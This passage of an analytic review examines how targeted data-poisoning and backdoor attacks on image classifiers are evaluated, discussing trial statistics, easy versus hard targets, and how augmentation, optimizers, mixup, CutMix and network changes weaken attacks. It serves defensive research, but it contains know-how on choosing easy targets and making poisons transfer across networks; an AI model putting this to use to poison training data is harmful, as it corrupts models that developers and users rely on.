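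The original experiments varied much less. The fine-tuning experiments of Shafahi and colleagues covered only two class pairs, with 30 trials per setting. Zhu and colleagues attacked only 50 images, all of frogs, and started every attack from the same five ship images. Saha and colleagues drew their class pairs at random but used only ten. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the Feature Collision and Convex Polytope experiments also reused the same trained networks each time.

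Running more trials doesn't show the effect of anything that stays the same across them. After 50 trials, each with a different frog image, a tester has a fair idea of how the attack does on other frogs, but knows nothing about how it does on trucks or with a different set of ship images. If ships happen to make unusually good poisons, all 50 trials share that advantage.

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked the effect of fixing the target and base classes by rerunning two baselines with the original pairs. Feature Collision succeeded in 80% of trials with airplane targets and frog base images, compared with 92% for random pairs. Convex Polytope succeeded in 83% with frog targets and ship base images, compared with 88% for random pairs. Both attacks succeeded less often with the original pairs, so there is no sign that the original choice of classes made them look more effective.

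### How far chance can move a rate

Chance affects any rate measured over a limited number of trials. The standard error estimates the size of this effect. If $N$ independent trials give a success rate $\hat p$, it is

$$\mathcal{E}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{N}} .$$

The standard error for the Feature Collision baseline is $\sqrt{0.92\times0.08/100}$, or about 2.7 percentage points. For 7 successes in 10 trials, it is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/10}$, or about 14.5 points. A range of two standard errors on each side contains the true rate about 95% of the time. That range is about 87% to 97% for the baseline and 41% to 99% for the 10-trial result. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials. Schwarzschild and colleagues call 100 trials a compromise, because every trial involves retraining a classifier.

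*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* counts the ten class pairs of Saha and colleagues among the small samples that give wide error bars. But each pair produced a percentage measured on 1,000 test images, not a single success or failure. If the reported 14-point spread between pairs is a standard deviation, the standard error of the average is $14/\sqrt{10}\approx4.4$ points, about the same as the 4.6 points for the rebuilt experiment with 100 trials.

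Standard errors also help in judging the fixed-pair results. The standard error of a difference between two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For Feature Collision, the gap is 12 points with a standard error of 4.8, so chance is unlikely to explain it. For Convex Polytope, the gap and its standard error are both 5 points, so chance could easily have produced the gap. These two comparisons by Schwarzschild and colleagues show a moderate change for Feature Collision and no clear change for Convex Polytope, although they write that success rates "change dramatically under random class pair sampling".

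The same calculation shows a larger discrepancy with the original Feature Collision paper. On airplanes and frogs, Shafahi and colleagues reported a 53% success rate, while the rebuilt experiment reached 80%. If the 53% also came from 30 trials, the 27-point gap has an error of 10 points. The rebuilt attack therefore seems stronger than the published one, and the choice of classes cannot be the reason. The longer fine-tuning may have contributed, but nobody has tested this. Any later drop from 92% will look larger than it would from the published 60%.

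Schwarzschild and colleagues accidentally replicated two of the baselines in an experiment on training-set size. They ran 50 trials each of Clean-Label Backdoor, with 500 poisons among 50,000 images, and Convex Polytope, with 5 among 500, the same numbers as in the baselines. Clean-Label Backdoor succeeded in 46 of 50 trials, reasonably close to the baseline's 86 of 100. Convex Polytope succeeded in all 50, compared with 88 of 100 in the baseline. If its true success rate had been the same in both runs, all 12 failures would have fallen in the baseline run only about once in 160 cases, so some undocumented difference between the runs is more likely. A change of 5 or 10 points from a baseline is therefore weak evidence that the condition being tested had an effect, even when the standard error is small.

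The formula is unreliable when nearly all trials have the same result. For 0 successes in 100 trials, it gives an error of zero, even though the true rate is still uncertain. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore set $\hat p=1/2$, where the formula reaches its maximum, when there are fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures. With 100 trials, this gives $\sqrt{0.25/100}=0.05$, so the paper reports results such as 1% with an error of 5 points. The 5 points are an upper limit on the error and not a realistic range, since the true rate cannot be −4%. An attack with a true rate of 3% would fail in all 100 trials only about 5% of the time, so a score of zero makes rates much above 3% unlikely. But 100 trials are too few to reliably rank an attack that scored 1% against one that scored 4%.

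### What happens without any poisons

An attack can also have a success rate above zero even if its poisons have no effect. Suppose a clean model classifies 80% of test images correctly among ten classes. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it gives each wrong label to $20/9\approx2.2\%$ of images. A tester who picks a target and a wrong label at random would then record about 2 successes in 100 trials with no poisons in the training set. The benchmark's transfer-learning tests on CIFAR-10 roughly match this example. A clean ResNet-18 is 80.38% accurate in those tests. A clean VGG11, another standard network, is 74.95% accurate, so the same calculation gives 2.8%.

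A model is more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for a ship, so for a fixed pair of classes, the rate without poisons could be well above or below 2%. Choosing the attacker's label at random from the nine wrong ones solves this problem on average, because the label then matches the model's existing mistake one time in nine, whatever the pattern of mistakes.

The direct check is a no-poison control, which means training the same victim model on the unaltered base images and counting how often the target still receives the attacker's label. The control makes little difference to baseline success rates between 69% and 92%, but it is needed to tell whether an attack that succeeds 2% of the time has any effect at all.

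Backdoor attacks also need a control for the trigger, because a patch can cause errors by covering part of the picture. In Saha and colleagues' control, a clean model correctly classified 99.3% of source images with the trigger pasted on, so the patch alone caused almost no errors. Turner and colleagues left out test images that already belonged to the attacker's chosen class, which would have counted as false successes. Those images make up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set, and the clean models were 87% accurate without augmentation, so including them would have given even a clean model a success rate of nearly 9%.

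### Easy and hard targets

Random sampling gives a fair average over targets, but the average can hide large differences between them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured these differences with Witches' Brew, the gradient-alignment attack. They tried to have each of the first 100 airplane images in the CIFAR-10 test set misclassified as each of the nine other classes, with eight trials for each of the 900 combinations. The attacker could alter 1% of the training set, and the victim trained a ResNet-18 from scratch.

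The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded in all eight trials for 58.67% of the combinations and in fewer than 40% of trials for 17.44% of them. Chance must explain some of this spread, because each combination had only eight trials, but most of it reflects real differences in how difficult the combinations were to attack. If every combination had the same true success rate of 78.94%, the attack would succeed in all eight trials for only about 15% of them, and in fewer than 40% of trials for about 1%.

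Xu and colleagues wanted to predict the difficulty of a target without running an attack. Their main measure is ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the share of checks during clean training in which the model gives an image its correct label. For a target $x_t$ with correct label $y_t$,

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_{m,n}(x_t)=y_t\},$$

where $f_{m,n}(x_t)$ is the label the model gives after epoch $n$ of training run $m$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. On CIFAR-10 they used 100 runs of 40 epochs, so each image's EPA summarises 4,000 predictions. Their hypothesis was that an image whose label keeps changing during clean training lies near a decision boundary, so a few poisons can push it across.

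They then chose the 50 images in each class with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, and attacked each image with every wrong label, for a total of 72,000 trials. For airplanes, the success rate was 47.28% on high-EPA targets and 93.83% on low-EPA targets. Among car images, the attack succeeded in 22% of trials on one with an EPA of 0.9988, 90% on one with 0.6775, and 99% on one with 0.0275.

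Clean models misclassified the third car in more than 97% of checks, which shows why the no-poison control matters. Among the 9,000 combinations in the large experiment, Xu and colleagues found 1,135 in which a clean model already gave the attacker's label. They removed these before comparing wrong labels with each other, but do not describe removing them before comparing high and low EPA. Some of the 93.83% may therefore be errors that the poisons did not cause.

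Other results show that such errors cannot explain the whole gap. Xu and colleagues compared airplanes with very high EPA to airplanes with somewhat lower EPA that the clean model still classified correctly with over 98% confidence. Attacks aiming for the label "bird" succeeded in 46.8% of trials on the first group and 90.5% on the second. In a transfer-learning test, they used only targets that every clean model had classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% of high-EPA targets and 94.7% of low-EPA ones, while Feature Collision succeeded on 1.2% and 28.4%, respectively.

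EPA is better at finding extremes than at ranking ordinary images. For 200 random airplanes, its correlation with the success rate was −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope but only −0.144 for Witches' Brew, where it accounted for about 2% of the variation. It also predicts little when the attack is strong enough to succeed on almost every image. With 1% of the data poisoned, the success rate was 96.3% for ten hard dog images and 98.8% for ten easy ones. With 0.1% poisoned, the rates were 26.3% and 66.2%.

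EPA failed to predict which images were easier to poison on TinyImageNet. Xu and colleagues tested two attacks, each with two wrong labels, on images from one class. In three of the four comparisons, the images with the lowest EPA were the hardest to poison. With Witches' Brew and the first wrong label, for example, the success rate was 65.6% for high EPA, 84.4% for middle EPA and 25.0% for low EPA. Xu and colleagues suggest that 500 training images per class are too few for stable predictions during training. They also computed EPA from only 8 training runs instead of 100. Every success rate in this test is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests four targets per group with eight trials each, so the sample was probably too small to show that low-EPA images are generally harder to poison.

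EPA also takes no account of which wrong label the attacker wants, although this matters too. For ship targets, the average success rate was 67% for the hardest wrong label and 93% for the easiest. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the poisoning distance. It starts from a clean model with weights $\theta$ and finds the smallest single step that produces the wrong label:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ \text{the model with weights }\theta-\eta g\text{ labels }x_t\text{ as }y_{\text{adv}}\},$$

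where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label. In eight of the ten classes, the average distance was shorter for the easiest wrong label than for the hardest, as expected. Cats and horses were the exceptions.

### Which targets to report

Xu and colleagues recommend ranking the test images by EPA and reporting the success rate on the hardest few percent. They argue that security guarantees concern the worst case, so success on easy targets exaggerates what an attack can do. This is the right test for a claim that an attack works on any target, because an attacker who needs a particular suitcase to pass a scanner cannot switch to an easier one.

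But the hardest target is the worst case for the attacker, not for the victim, who is most at risk when the attacker can pick an easy target from many images. Shafahi and colleagues noted in 2018 that a smart attacker would do this, but their evidence was weak, because the gain of 17 points from attacking the least confidently classified airplanes has a standard error of about 11. The EPA results are much stronger evidence, with a success rate of 47% on hard airplanes and 94% on easier ones.

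An attacker with similar training data can compute EPA as easily as an evaluator can. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the added risk small because attackers could always find easy targets by trial and error. Attackers also have less freedom to choose targets in practice than in a test set. They must have a reason to want a particular image misclassified, and they must know exactly which image the victim's model will receive, since the attack often fails even on a mirror image of the target.

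The average success rate over random targets measures the threat from an attacker who cannot choose the target. It is a reasonable way to compare attacks if all of them are tested on the same random targets, but it overstates the threat to a hard target and understates the threat from an attacker who can choose an easy one. Reporting the success rates on the easiest and hardest targets alongside the average would cover all three cases.

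## Changing the training recipe: augmentation and optimizer

None of the four baselines used data augmentation, although most people who train image classifiers do. Schwarzschild and colleagues re-ran the attacks with two kinds of augmentation, random crops and flips, and with normalization. A random crop pads the picture with a few blank pixels on each side and cuts out a window of the original size, which shifts the content slightly. A random flip mirrors the picture left to right half the time. Normalization rescales each colour channel to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

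They ran Feature Collision and Convex Polytope with both Adam, the optimizer in the original papers, and SGD with momentum, which they call the dominant optimizer for this kind of network. SGD applies the same learning rate to every weight, and momentum adds part of each step to the next.

| Attack | Baseline | Adam, with crops and flips | SGD, with crops and flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92% | 42% | 51% |
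| Convex Polytope | 88% | 37% | 12% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 86% | – | 1% |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 69% | – | 11% |

Every attack's success rate fell by at least 41 percentage points. The standard error of these drops is at most 7 points. Two similar runs of Convex Polytope differed by an unexplained 12 points, but that is still much smaller than the drops. The baseline for Hidden-Trigger Backdoor is a little uncertain, because two other tables in the paper imply 59% instead of 69%, but the drop from 59% would still be 48 points.

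Some attacks failed more often than others. Clean-Label Backdoor succeeded once in 100 trials, about the rate expected from the ordinary mistakes of a model trained without poisons. Feature Collision still worked about half the time with SGD, so crops and flips alone are a poor defense against it.

The paper's text gives a success rate of 19.09% for Convex Polytope with SGD, while its table gives 12%. A rate of 19.09% is impossible with 100 trials but matches 21 successes in 110, so it may be left over from an earlier run. Both figures are far below 88%, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.

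### Which change caused the drop

Normalization and augmentation were added together for Feature Collision and Clean-Label Backdoor, so their effects cannot be separated. The Convex Polytope and Hidden-Trigger Backdoor baselines already used normalization. Augmentation was the only change for Hidden-Trigger Backdoor, so the drop in its success rate from 69% to 11% is the experiment's clearest evidence of augmentation's effect.

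Accuracy on clean test images gives a hint about the other attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues list the average for ten networks of each kind:

| Network | Neither | Normalization only | Normalization, crops and flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet variant for Feature Collision | 73.96% | 74.45% | 82.36% (Adam), 85.91% (SGD) |
| AlexNet variant for Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | – | 77.35% | 84.30% |
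| ResNet-18 | 87.05% | 87.10% | 94.96% |
| MobileNetV2 | 82.11% | 82.04% | 93.36% |

Normalization changed accuracy on clean images by at most half a point, while crops and flips added 7 to 11 points with the same optimizer. So normalization probably does not account for a 50-point drop in an attack's success rate, though the benchmark includes no test of its effect on attacks by itself.

The same table shows that the high baseline rates came from attacks on weak models. The Feature Collision victim misclassified 26% of clean test images. ResNet-18, the Convex Polytope victim, misclassified 13% without augmentation and 5% with it. A developer would add crops and flips for that improvement alone, so the baselines measure attacks on models trained without an easy and familiar step.

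### Why augmentation weakens a poison

In Feature Collision, the attacker makes $\phi(x_p)$ nearly equal to $\phi(x_t)$ for the poison exactly as it is stored. A victim who uses augmentation trains on $a(x_p)$ instead, where $a$ is a new random crop and flip each time. The attack then needs

$$\|\phi(a(x_p))-\phi(x_t)\|$$

to be small for most choices of $a$, but the attacker minimised the distance only for the unshifted picture.

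The victim model rarely trains on the exact image the attacker made. If crops shift the content by up to 4 pixels in each direction, a common choice for CIFAR-10, there are $9\times9=81$ possible shifts and two orientations, so a poison appears unaltered once in 162 uses on average. With 50 poisons and 20 epochs, that is about 6 of 1,000 uses.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a poison at $(1,3)$ tilted the boundary until the target airplane at $(1.2,\,3)$ was classified as a frog. Now suppose that cropping shifts the image and undoes most of the perturbation's effect, so the poison's vector lies at $(-1.5,\,0)$, close to the ordinary frogs at $(-2,0)$. The ordinary airplanes are at $(2,0)$, so the widest gap between the classes is centered on the vertical line $u=0.25$, and the target stays on the airplane side.

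Convex Polytope has even less room for error because its target may lie at the edge of the polytope, where a small movement of one or two corners can leave the target outside.

Augmentation also changes the feature extractor. A network trained on shifted and mirrored copies of its images learns to give all versions of an image similar feature vectors, so it should respond less to a pattern that works only at exact pixel positions. Even an attacker with a copy of this extractor may need larger pixel changes to produce a collision. The network is also more accurate, so fewer test images are likely to lie near a decision boundary, where a few poisons can change their predicted class.

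It is unclear which of these two effects caused the drops in the benchmark. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe adding augmentation when pre-training the networks. If the victims then trained on the poisons without augmentation, the poisons in three of the four attacks were never cropped or flipped, and for those attacks the change in the extractor must have caused the whole drop. The fourth attack, Clean-Label Backdoor, has no pre-training, so its poisons were cropped and flipped. A tester could separate the effects by making poisons on an extractor pre-trained with augmentation, then training the victim's last layer once with crops and flips and once without.

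The watermark, a faint copy of the target in each poison, may explain why Feature Collision's success rate fell the least. The copy still looks much like the target after augmentation shifts it, whereas a shifted pixel perturbation may no longer work.

### One corner or four

The 1% success rate for Clean-Label Backdoor fits the earlier finding by Turner and colleagues that crops and flips disable a trigger in one corner but not one repeated in all four. The re-run used the one-corner trigger, which was already known to fail under crops and flips, although Schwarzschild and colleagues' table of original conditions marks this attack as tested with augmentation.

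Turner and colleagues used random crops of 2 pixels. If this means that the picture can move by up to 2 pixels each way, there are 25 possible shifts, and a 3-by-3 patch in one corner stays whole in only 9 of them. The picture appears exactly as it does at test time, with no shift and no flip, only once in 50 uses. With patches in all four corners, at least one stays whole under any shift. Turner and colleagues also mirrored the patches so that a flip leaves the overall pattern unchanged.

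Augmentation strengthened the four-corner attack, although it also raised the models' clean accuracy from 87% to 92%. More accurate models are therefore not always harder to poison. The benchmark did not re-run the four-corner version, so its 1% score is fair only for the one-corner trigger and does not contradict the original paper.

The trigger's position may matter for Hidden-Trigger Backdoor too. Saha and colleagues report that their attack works with the trigger pasted at random locations on new images, while the re-run always put it in the lower right corner. But the attack's poisoned images do not contain the trigger, so a crop cannot cut it off during training. If the explanation above is right, the attack fails under augmentation for the same reasons as Feature Collision.

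### Adam and SGD

Schwarzschild and colleagues write that "models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison". Their results support this for Convex Polytope, which had a success rate of 37% with Adam and 12% with SGD, a gap of 25 points that is more than four times its standard error. Feature Collision's success rate rose from 42% with Adam to 51% with SGD, but this 9-point gap could be chance. Hidden-Trigger Backdoor had a baseline success rate of 69% on networks trained with SGD, so SGD without augmentation did not stop that attack either.

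Measuring the optimizer's effect properly requires runs with all four combinations of Adam or SGD, with or without augmentation. The experiment has no clearly identified run that used SGD without augmentation for either Feature Collision or Convex Polytope.

It is also unclear which optimizer was used to train the feature extractors behind the 88% baseline for Convex Polytope. Schwarzschild and colleagues list the pre-trained networks they used, but the list contains no ResNet-18 trained with Adam. The list may be incomplete, but if it is complete, even the baseline used feature extractors trained with SGD, and the comparison changed the optimizer only for the last layer.

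That difference alone could matter a great deal. Convex Polytope relies on the last layer fitting the poisons, and Zhu and colleagues had chosen their Adam settings to encourage this. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), a paper on defending against poisoning, cites the benchmark when noting that Convex Polytope can be brittle to the amount of training data and the optimizer settings. In that paper's experiments with the attack, the victim trained the last layer for only 10 epochs, using Adam with a high learning rate of 0.1.

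How well the network fits the poisons may also explain why Feature Collision succeeded slightly less often with Adam than with SGD. With augmentation, the AlexNet variant reached 90.35% accuracy on its training images with Adam and 98.77% with SGD. A network that misclassifies about a tenth of its training images may also misclassify some of the poisons, which would make the attack less likely to succeed.

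*BackWeak* (2025) found little difference between SGD and Adam, though in another kind of attack. The attacker adds a backdoor to a "teacher" network by fine-tuning it, and the backdoor passes to "student" networks that learn from the teacher's outputs. SGD gave higher success rates on CIFAR-10, and Adam generally gave higher ones on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The experiment used a learning rate 100 times smaller for Adam to keep the steps similarly small. This was sensible, because the effect of step size could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of the optimizer. But the attacker chose the optimizer, so the results are weak evidence about a victim who chooses one without knowing about the poisons.

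### Mixup and CutMix

Crops and flips alter one picture at a time, while stronger kinds of augmentation, such as mixup and CutMix, combine several. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) tested these two methods as defenses in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*. Goldblum, Gupta and Goldstein co-authored both this paper and the benchmark.

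Mixup blends $k$ training images and their labels with the same random weights:

$$\hat{x}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i x_i,\qquad \hat{y}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i y_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1 .$$

An image that blends 60% dog and 40% truck is labeled "60% dog, 40% truck". CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label by area. If a rectangle from a truck picture covers a quarter of a dog picture, the label is 75% dog and 25% truck.

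Borgnia and colleagues expected mixup to help because targeted poisoning creates a small, irregular region around the target where the model gives the wrong label. Mixup trains the model to change its output gradually between images, which should smooth such regions away.

They first tested a simple backdoor. They pasted a 4-by-4-pixel patch onto every CIFAR-10 training image of one class, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, and checked whether patched images of another class received the first class's label. The success rate was 100% with ordinary training, 100% with mixup and 36% with CutMix. Mixup leaves a faint patch in every blend that includes the poisoned class, so the patch still predicts the label. CutMix can cut the patch apart or cover it, so the model has to learn what the class really looks like.

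CutMix also raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%, but most of that gain came from undoing the attack's damage. When every image of a class has the patch, the model can rely on the patch and fail to recognise clean images of that class, which make up a tenth of the test set. A victim would probably notice the resulting drop in accuracy. In a less conspicuous version of the attack, with the patch on only 10% of the class, accuracy was 94% without CutMix and 95% with it. CutMix lowered the attack's success rate from 57% to 23%, and mixup lowered it to 42%.

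These figures are averages of only four runs. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the paper, repeated the test with 20. With the whole class patched, CutMix reduced the success rate from 98.3% to 14.1%, a much larger effect than in the first paper, while mixup again failed to reduce it (99.8%). With 10% of the class patched, CutMix reduced the rate from 45.6% to 7.0%, and mixup reduced it to 23.9%.

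The second test in the 2020 paper used gradient matching, the method behind Witches' Brew, which accounts for augmentation when making the poisons. The attacker could change 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images by up to 16/255, and the victim trained a ResNet-18 from scratch. Each of the 20 runs had a random target and a random wrong label. Borgnia and colleagues tested one attacker who did not know about the defense and another who adapted to it by making the poisons on a network trained with the same augmentation as the victim's.

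| Victim's training | Attacker unaware | Attacker adapts | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup of two images | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |
| DP-SGD, less noise | 77% | 86% | 91.33% |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

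Cutout blacks out a random patch of each image. MaxUp makes several augmented copies of each image and trains on the copy with the highest loss. DP-SGD limits the influence of individual images by clipping their gradients and adding random noise.

Mixup of two images halved the success rate of the unaware attacker. It is hard to say whether it helped against the adapting attacker, because the difference between 90% and 72% is only about 1.5 times its standard error with 20 runs. The extended paper gives the second rate as 72.73%, which is impossible with 20 runs but matches 8 successes in 11, so the sample may have been smaller.

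CutMix appears to do better when the attacker adapts to it, with the attack succeeding 60% of the time instead of 75%. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that the attacker cannot know where the rectangle will fall, which may explain why adapting did not help. But knowing about CutMix cannot make an attacker worse off, because they can still use the ordinary poisons. A cautious tester would therefore take the higher rate, 75%, as CutMix's score, which gives it no clear advantage over mixup.

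The phrase "without an accuracy tradeoff" in the paper's title holds for the weaker defenses in the table. Mixup of two images and CutMix each lowered accuracy by about half a point. Mixup of four images and MaxUp, which reduced the unaware attacker's success rate to 5%, lowered accuracy by about 5 and 6 points, respectively. MaxUp still offered a better tradeoff than DP-SGD with more noise, which lowered accuracy by 10 points and let the adapting attacker succeed twice as often.

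The extended paper also tried mixup and CutMix on the four attacks from the benchmark's baselines, with 20 trials each:

| Attack | No defense | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Convex Polytope | 95% | 70% | 50% |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 65% | 25% | 15% |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 60% | 20% | 10% |

This again shows that all four attacks are sensitive to augmentation, but the order is different. Here Feature Collision lost almost all of its effect and Convex Polytope kept the most. In the benchmark, with SGD, crops and flips, Feature Collision kept 51% and Convex Polytope only 12%. Borgnia and colleagues explain their result by saying that Feature Collision makes each poison independently, while Convex Polytope surrounds the target with several poisons that work together. That explanation would also predict that Convex Polytope holds up better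 under crops and flips, which the benchmark did not find. The two papers used different numbers of trials and may have used different setups, so their results don't support a general ranking of how well the attacks withstand augmentation.

On ImageNet, the success rate of gradient matching fell from 90% to 50% with mixup of two images and to 30% with mixup of four. The experiment had only 10 trials, but mixup also lowered the success rate on CIFAR-10.

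*DP-InstaHide* also offers a mathematical reason to expect mixup to help, based on differential privacy. A randomised procedure $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set of outcomes $U$,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D)\in U]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D')\in U]+\delta .$$

When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, one example can hardly change what the model learns. Borgnia and colleagues prove that adding random noise to mixtures of $k$ images makes $\epsilon$ at least $k$ times smaller than adding noise to separate images does. Intuitively, each image makes up only $1/k$ of a mixture, so less noise is enough to hide it.

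The guarantee covers mixup with added noise, not the plain mixup in the tests above. It also weakens quickly as the number of poisons grows. With $\delta=0$, changing $P$ examples can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to $e^{P\epsilon}$. For $\epsilon=0.01$, one poison can raise that probability by at most about 1%, while 500 poisons could multiply it by up to $e^5\approx148$.

### Tests and reviews from 2026

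Recent reviews still disagree about how much augmentation helps. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites Borgnia and colleagues for the claim that methods such as mixup and CutMix dilute backdoor triggers. Mixup did so only when part of the class carried the patch. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026) concludes that poisoning attacks have "unpredictable reactions to data augmentation". Its examples are a backdoor that mixup and CutMix weakened and error-minimizing noise, which reportedly withstands both. The different responses are not very surprising, because error-minimizing noise has a very different aim from a backdoor: it is meant to make a whole dataset useless for training.

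A direct test of crops and flips comes from Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, who trained a 110-layer ResNet from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with SGD. The attack was a backdoor with an L-shaped trigger and wrong labels on the poisons. Random crops to 28 by 28 pixels and random flips did not effectively stop it by themselves. They did help in combination with a penalty on the model's sensitivity to small pixel changes,

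$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|^2 ,$$

which the victim adds to the training loss. Here $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. With both measures in place, the attacker needed to poison a much larger share of the data. A stronger penalty always reduced clean accuracy, and training for 450 epochs instead of 90 recovered some of the lost fit but also made the poisons more effective.

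Granziol's attacker had two advantages over those in the benchmark. The poisons had wrong labels, so the trigger was the only feature that could explain those labels, and the augmentation test appears among the experiments where the attacker could access the training pipeline as well as the data. Clean-label poisons are much easier for crops and flips to disrupt because they depend on a delicate perturbation or on a trigger that competes with correct image content.

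## Changing the victim's network and the way it learns

Feature Collision, Convex Polytope and Hidden-Trigger Backdoor all depend on the victim's network giving images roughly the same feature vectors as the attacker's network does. The victim can prevent this through an ordinary decision to use a different network or to train the feature extractor in a way the attacker did not plan for.

### A different network

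The baselines for Feature Collision and Hidden-Trigger Backdoor used variants of AlexNet, and the one for Clean-Label Backdoor used a narrow ResNet. Schwarzschild and colleagues think a realistic victim is unlikely to use any of these networks, so they repeated the tests with ResNet-18 victims. In a separate black-box test, they made poisons using each baseline's network, then trained a victim with a different architecture on those poisons.

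| Attack | Baseline | ResNet-18 victim | Black-box victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92% | 4% | 4% (ResNet-18) |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 88% (the baseline itself) | 16% (MobileNetV2) |
| Clean-Label Backdoor | 86% | 80% | 86% (the baseline itself) |
| Hidden-Trigger Backdoor | 69% | 18% | 2% (ResNet-18) |

Feature Collision lost nearly all of its effect. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data without augmentation would give a random target the attacker's label about 1.4% of the time, so 100 trials without poisons would produce four or more apparent successes about 6% of the time.

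Hidden-Trigger Backdoor succeeded 18% of the time in one test and 2% in the other, although the victim was a ResNet-18 both times. The gap is about four times its standard error, so the tests must have differed in some other way. Most likely the attacker made the poisons on a ResNet-18 in the first test and on AlexNet in the second. If so, the attack lost about 50 points because ResNet-18 is harder to poison even when the attacker has a copy of it, and another 16 because the attacker made the poisons on a different network from the victim's.

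ResNet-18's capacity may be one reason it resists Feature Collision. In this attack the victim retrains every layer, and Shafahi and colleagues argue that 50 varied poisons work because a "moderately-sized network" cannot learn features that separate the target from all of them. A larger network may be able to learn such features. Zhu and colleagues saw something similar when they ran the last-layer version of Convex Polytope against victims that retrained every layer. The attack never succeeded on ResNet-50 and did best on ResNet-18, even though the attacker's substitute networks included only the former. They attribute this to ResNet-18's weaker generalization.

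The switch to ResNet-18 probably also changed the optimizer from Adam to SGD. The change of optimizer is unlikely to explain an 88-point drop, because Feature Collision did no worse with SGD in the augmentation tests.

Clean-Label Backdoor's success rate fell by only 6 points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the difference could be chance. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not run a separate black-box test for this attack because its baseline is already one. The victim trains from scratch, so no trained victim network exists when the attacker makes the poisons. The attacker also uses a ResNet-18 in the baseline, while the victim trains a narrow ResNet. When the victim trained a ResNet-18 too, the success rate did not rise.

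The backdoor attack tolerates a change of network because it depends little on the attacker's copy of the victim's network. An image that is hard for one network to classify is often hard for another, and the trigger is the same patch of pixels for both. A feature-collision attack depends more on the copy because its poison images must land close to one particular point in the victim's feature space.

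### Why collisions rarely carry over

The attacker crafts a poison whose features are close to the target's in a known feature extractor, but they may not be close in another extractor. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a generalization problem. A poison can fit the attacker's substitute networks and fail on the victim's, just as a classifier can fit its training images and fail on new ones. For one target, they compared the attack's loss on the substitutes with its loss on victim networks. Randomly switching off units in the substitutes lowered the loss on the victims, and helped Convex Polytope much more than Feature Collision.

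They also give a geometric reason why Convex Polytope should tolerate more error. Suppose that an attack succeeds whenever the target lies within a distance $\rho$ of where it should be. For Feature Collision, the target must then lie within $\rho$ of a single poison. For Convex Polytope, it may lie within $\rho$ of any point in the shape that the poisons span. In the two-dimensional example, with poisons at $(0,3)$ and $(2,3)$ and $\rho=0.5$, the first region consists of two discs with a total area of

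$$2\pi\rho^2\approx1.57.$$

The second region also includes the strip along the segment between them, and its area is

$$\pi\rho^2+2\cdot2\rho\approx2.79.$$

In the black-box tests, Convex Polytope succeeded 16% of the time and Feature Collision 4%, which fits this ordering, though the two victims had different designs. The original Convex Polytope paper reported higher rates, but Zhu and colleagues made their poisons on many substitute networks, while the benchmark's attacker used only a ResNet-18, so the two results don't contradict each other.

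A low black-box score matters less if attackers can obtain the victim's extractor. Shafahi and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume they can, because many developers reuse well-known networks pre-trained on standard datasets. Zhu and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic for systems such as surveillance cameras and autonomous vehicles. Both can be right for different systems, since an attacker can download the same extractor when a developer uses a public one unchanged.

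### Making poisons on several networks

An attacker who does not know the victim's network can make the poisons on several designs at once, as Zhu and colleagues did. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this with frozen feature extractors pre-trained on CIFAR-100. The victim trained a new last layer on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 250 per class, and the perturbation limit was 8/255. The first version of the benchmark paper also gives results for gray-box attacks, where the attacker normally knows only the design of the victim's network. The final version leaves these out. With 250 poisons, the success rates were:

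| Attack | White-box | Gray-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision, one network | 93% | 27% | 17% |
| Feature Collision, several networks | 79% | 38% | 69% |
| Convex Polytope, one network | 49% | 9% | 5% |
| Convex Polytope, several networks | 47% | 18% | 37% |

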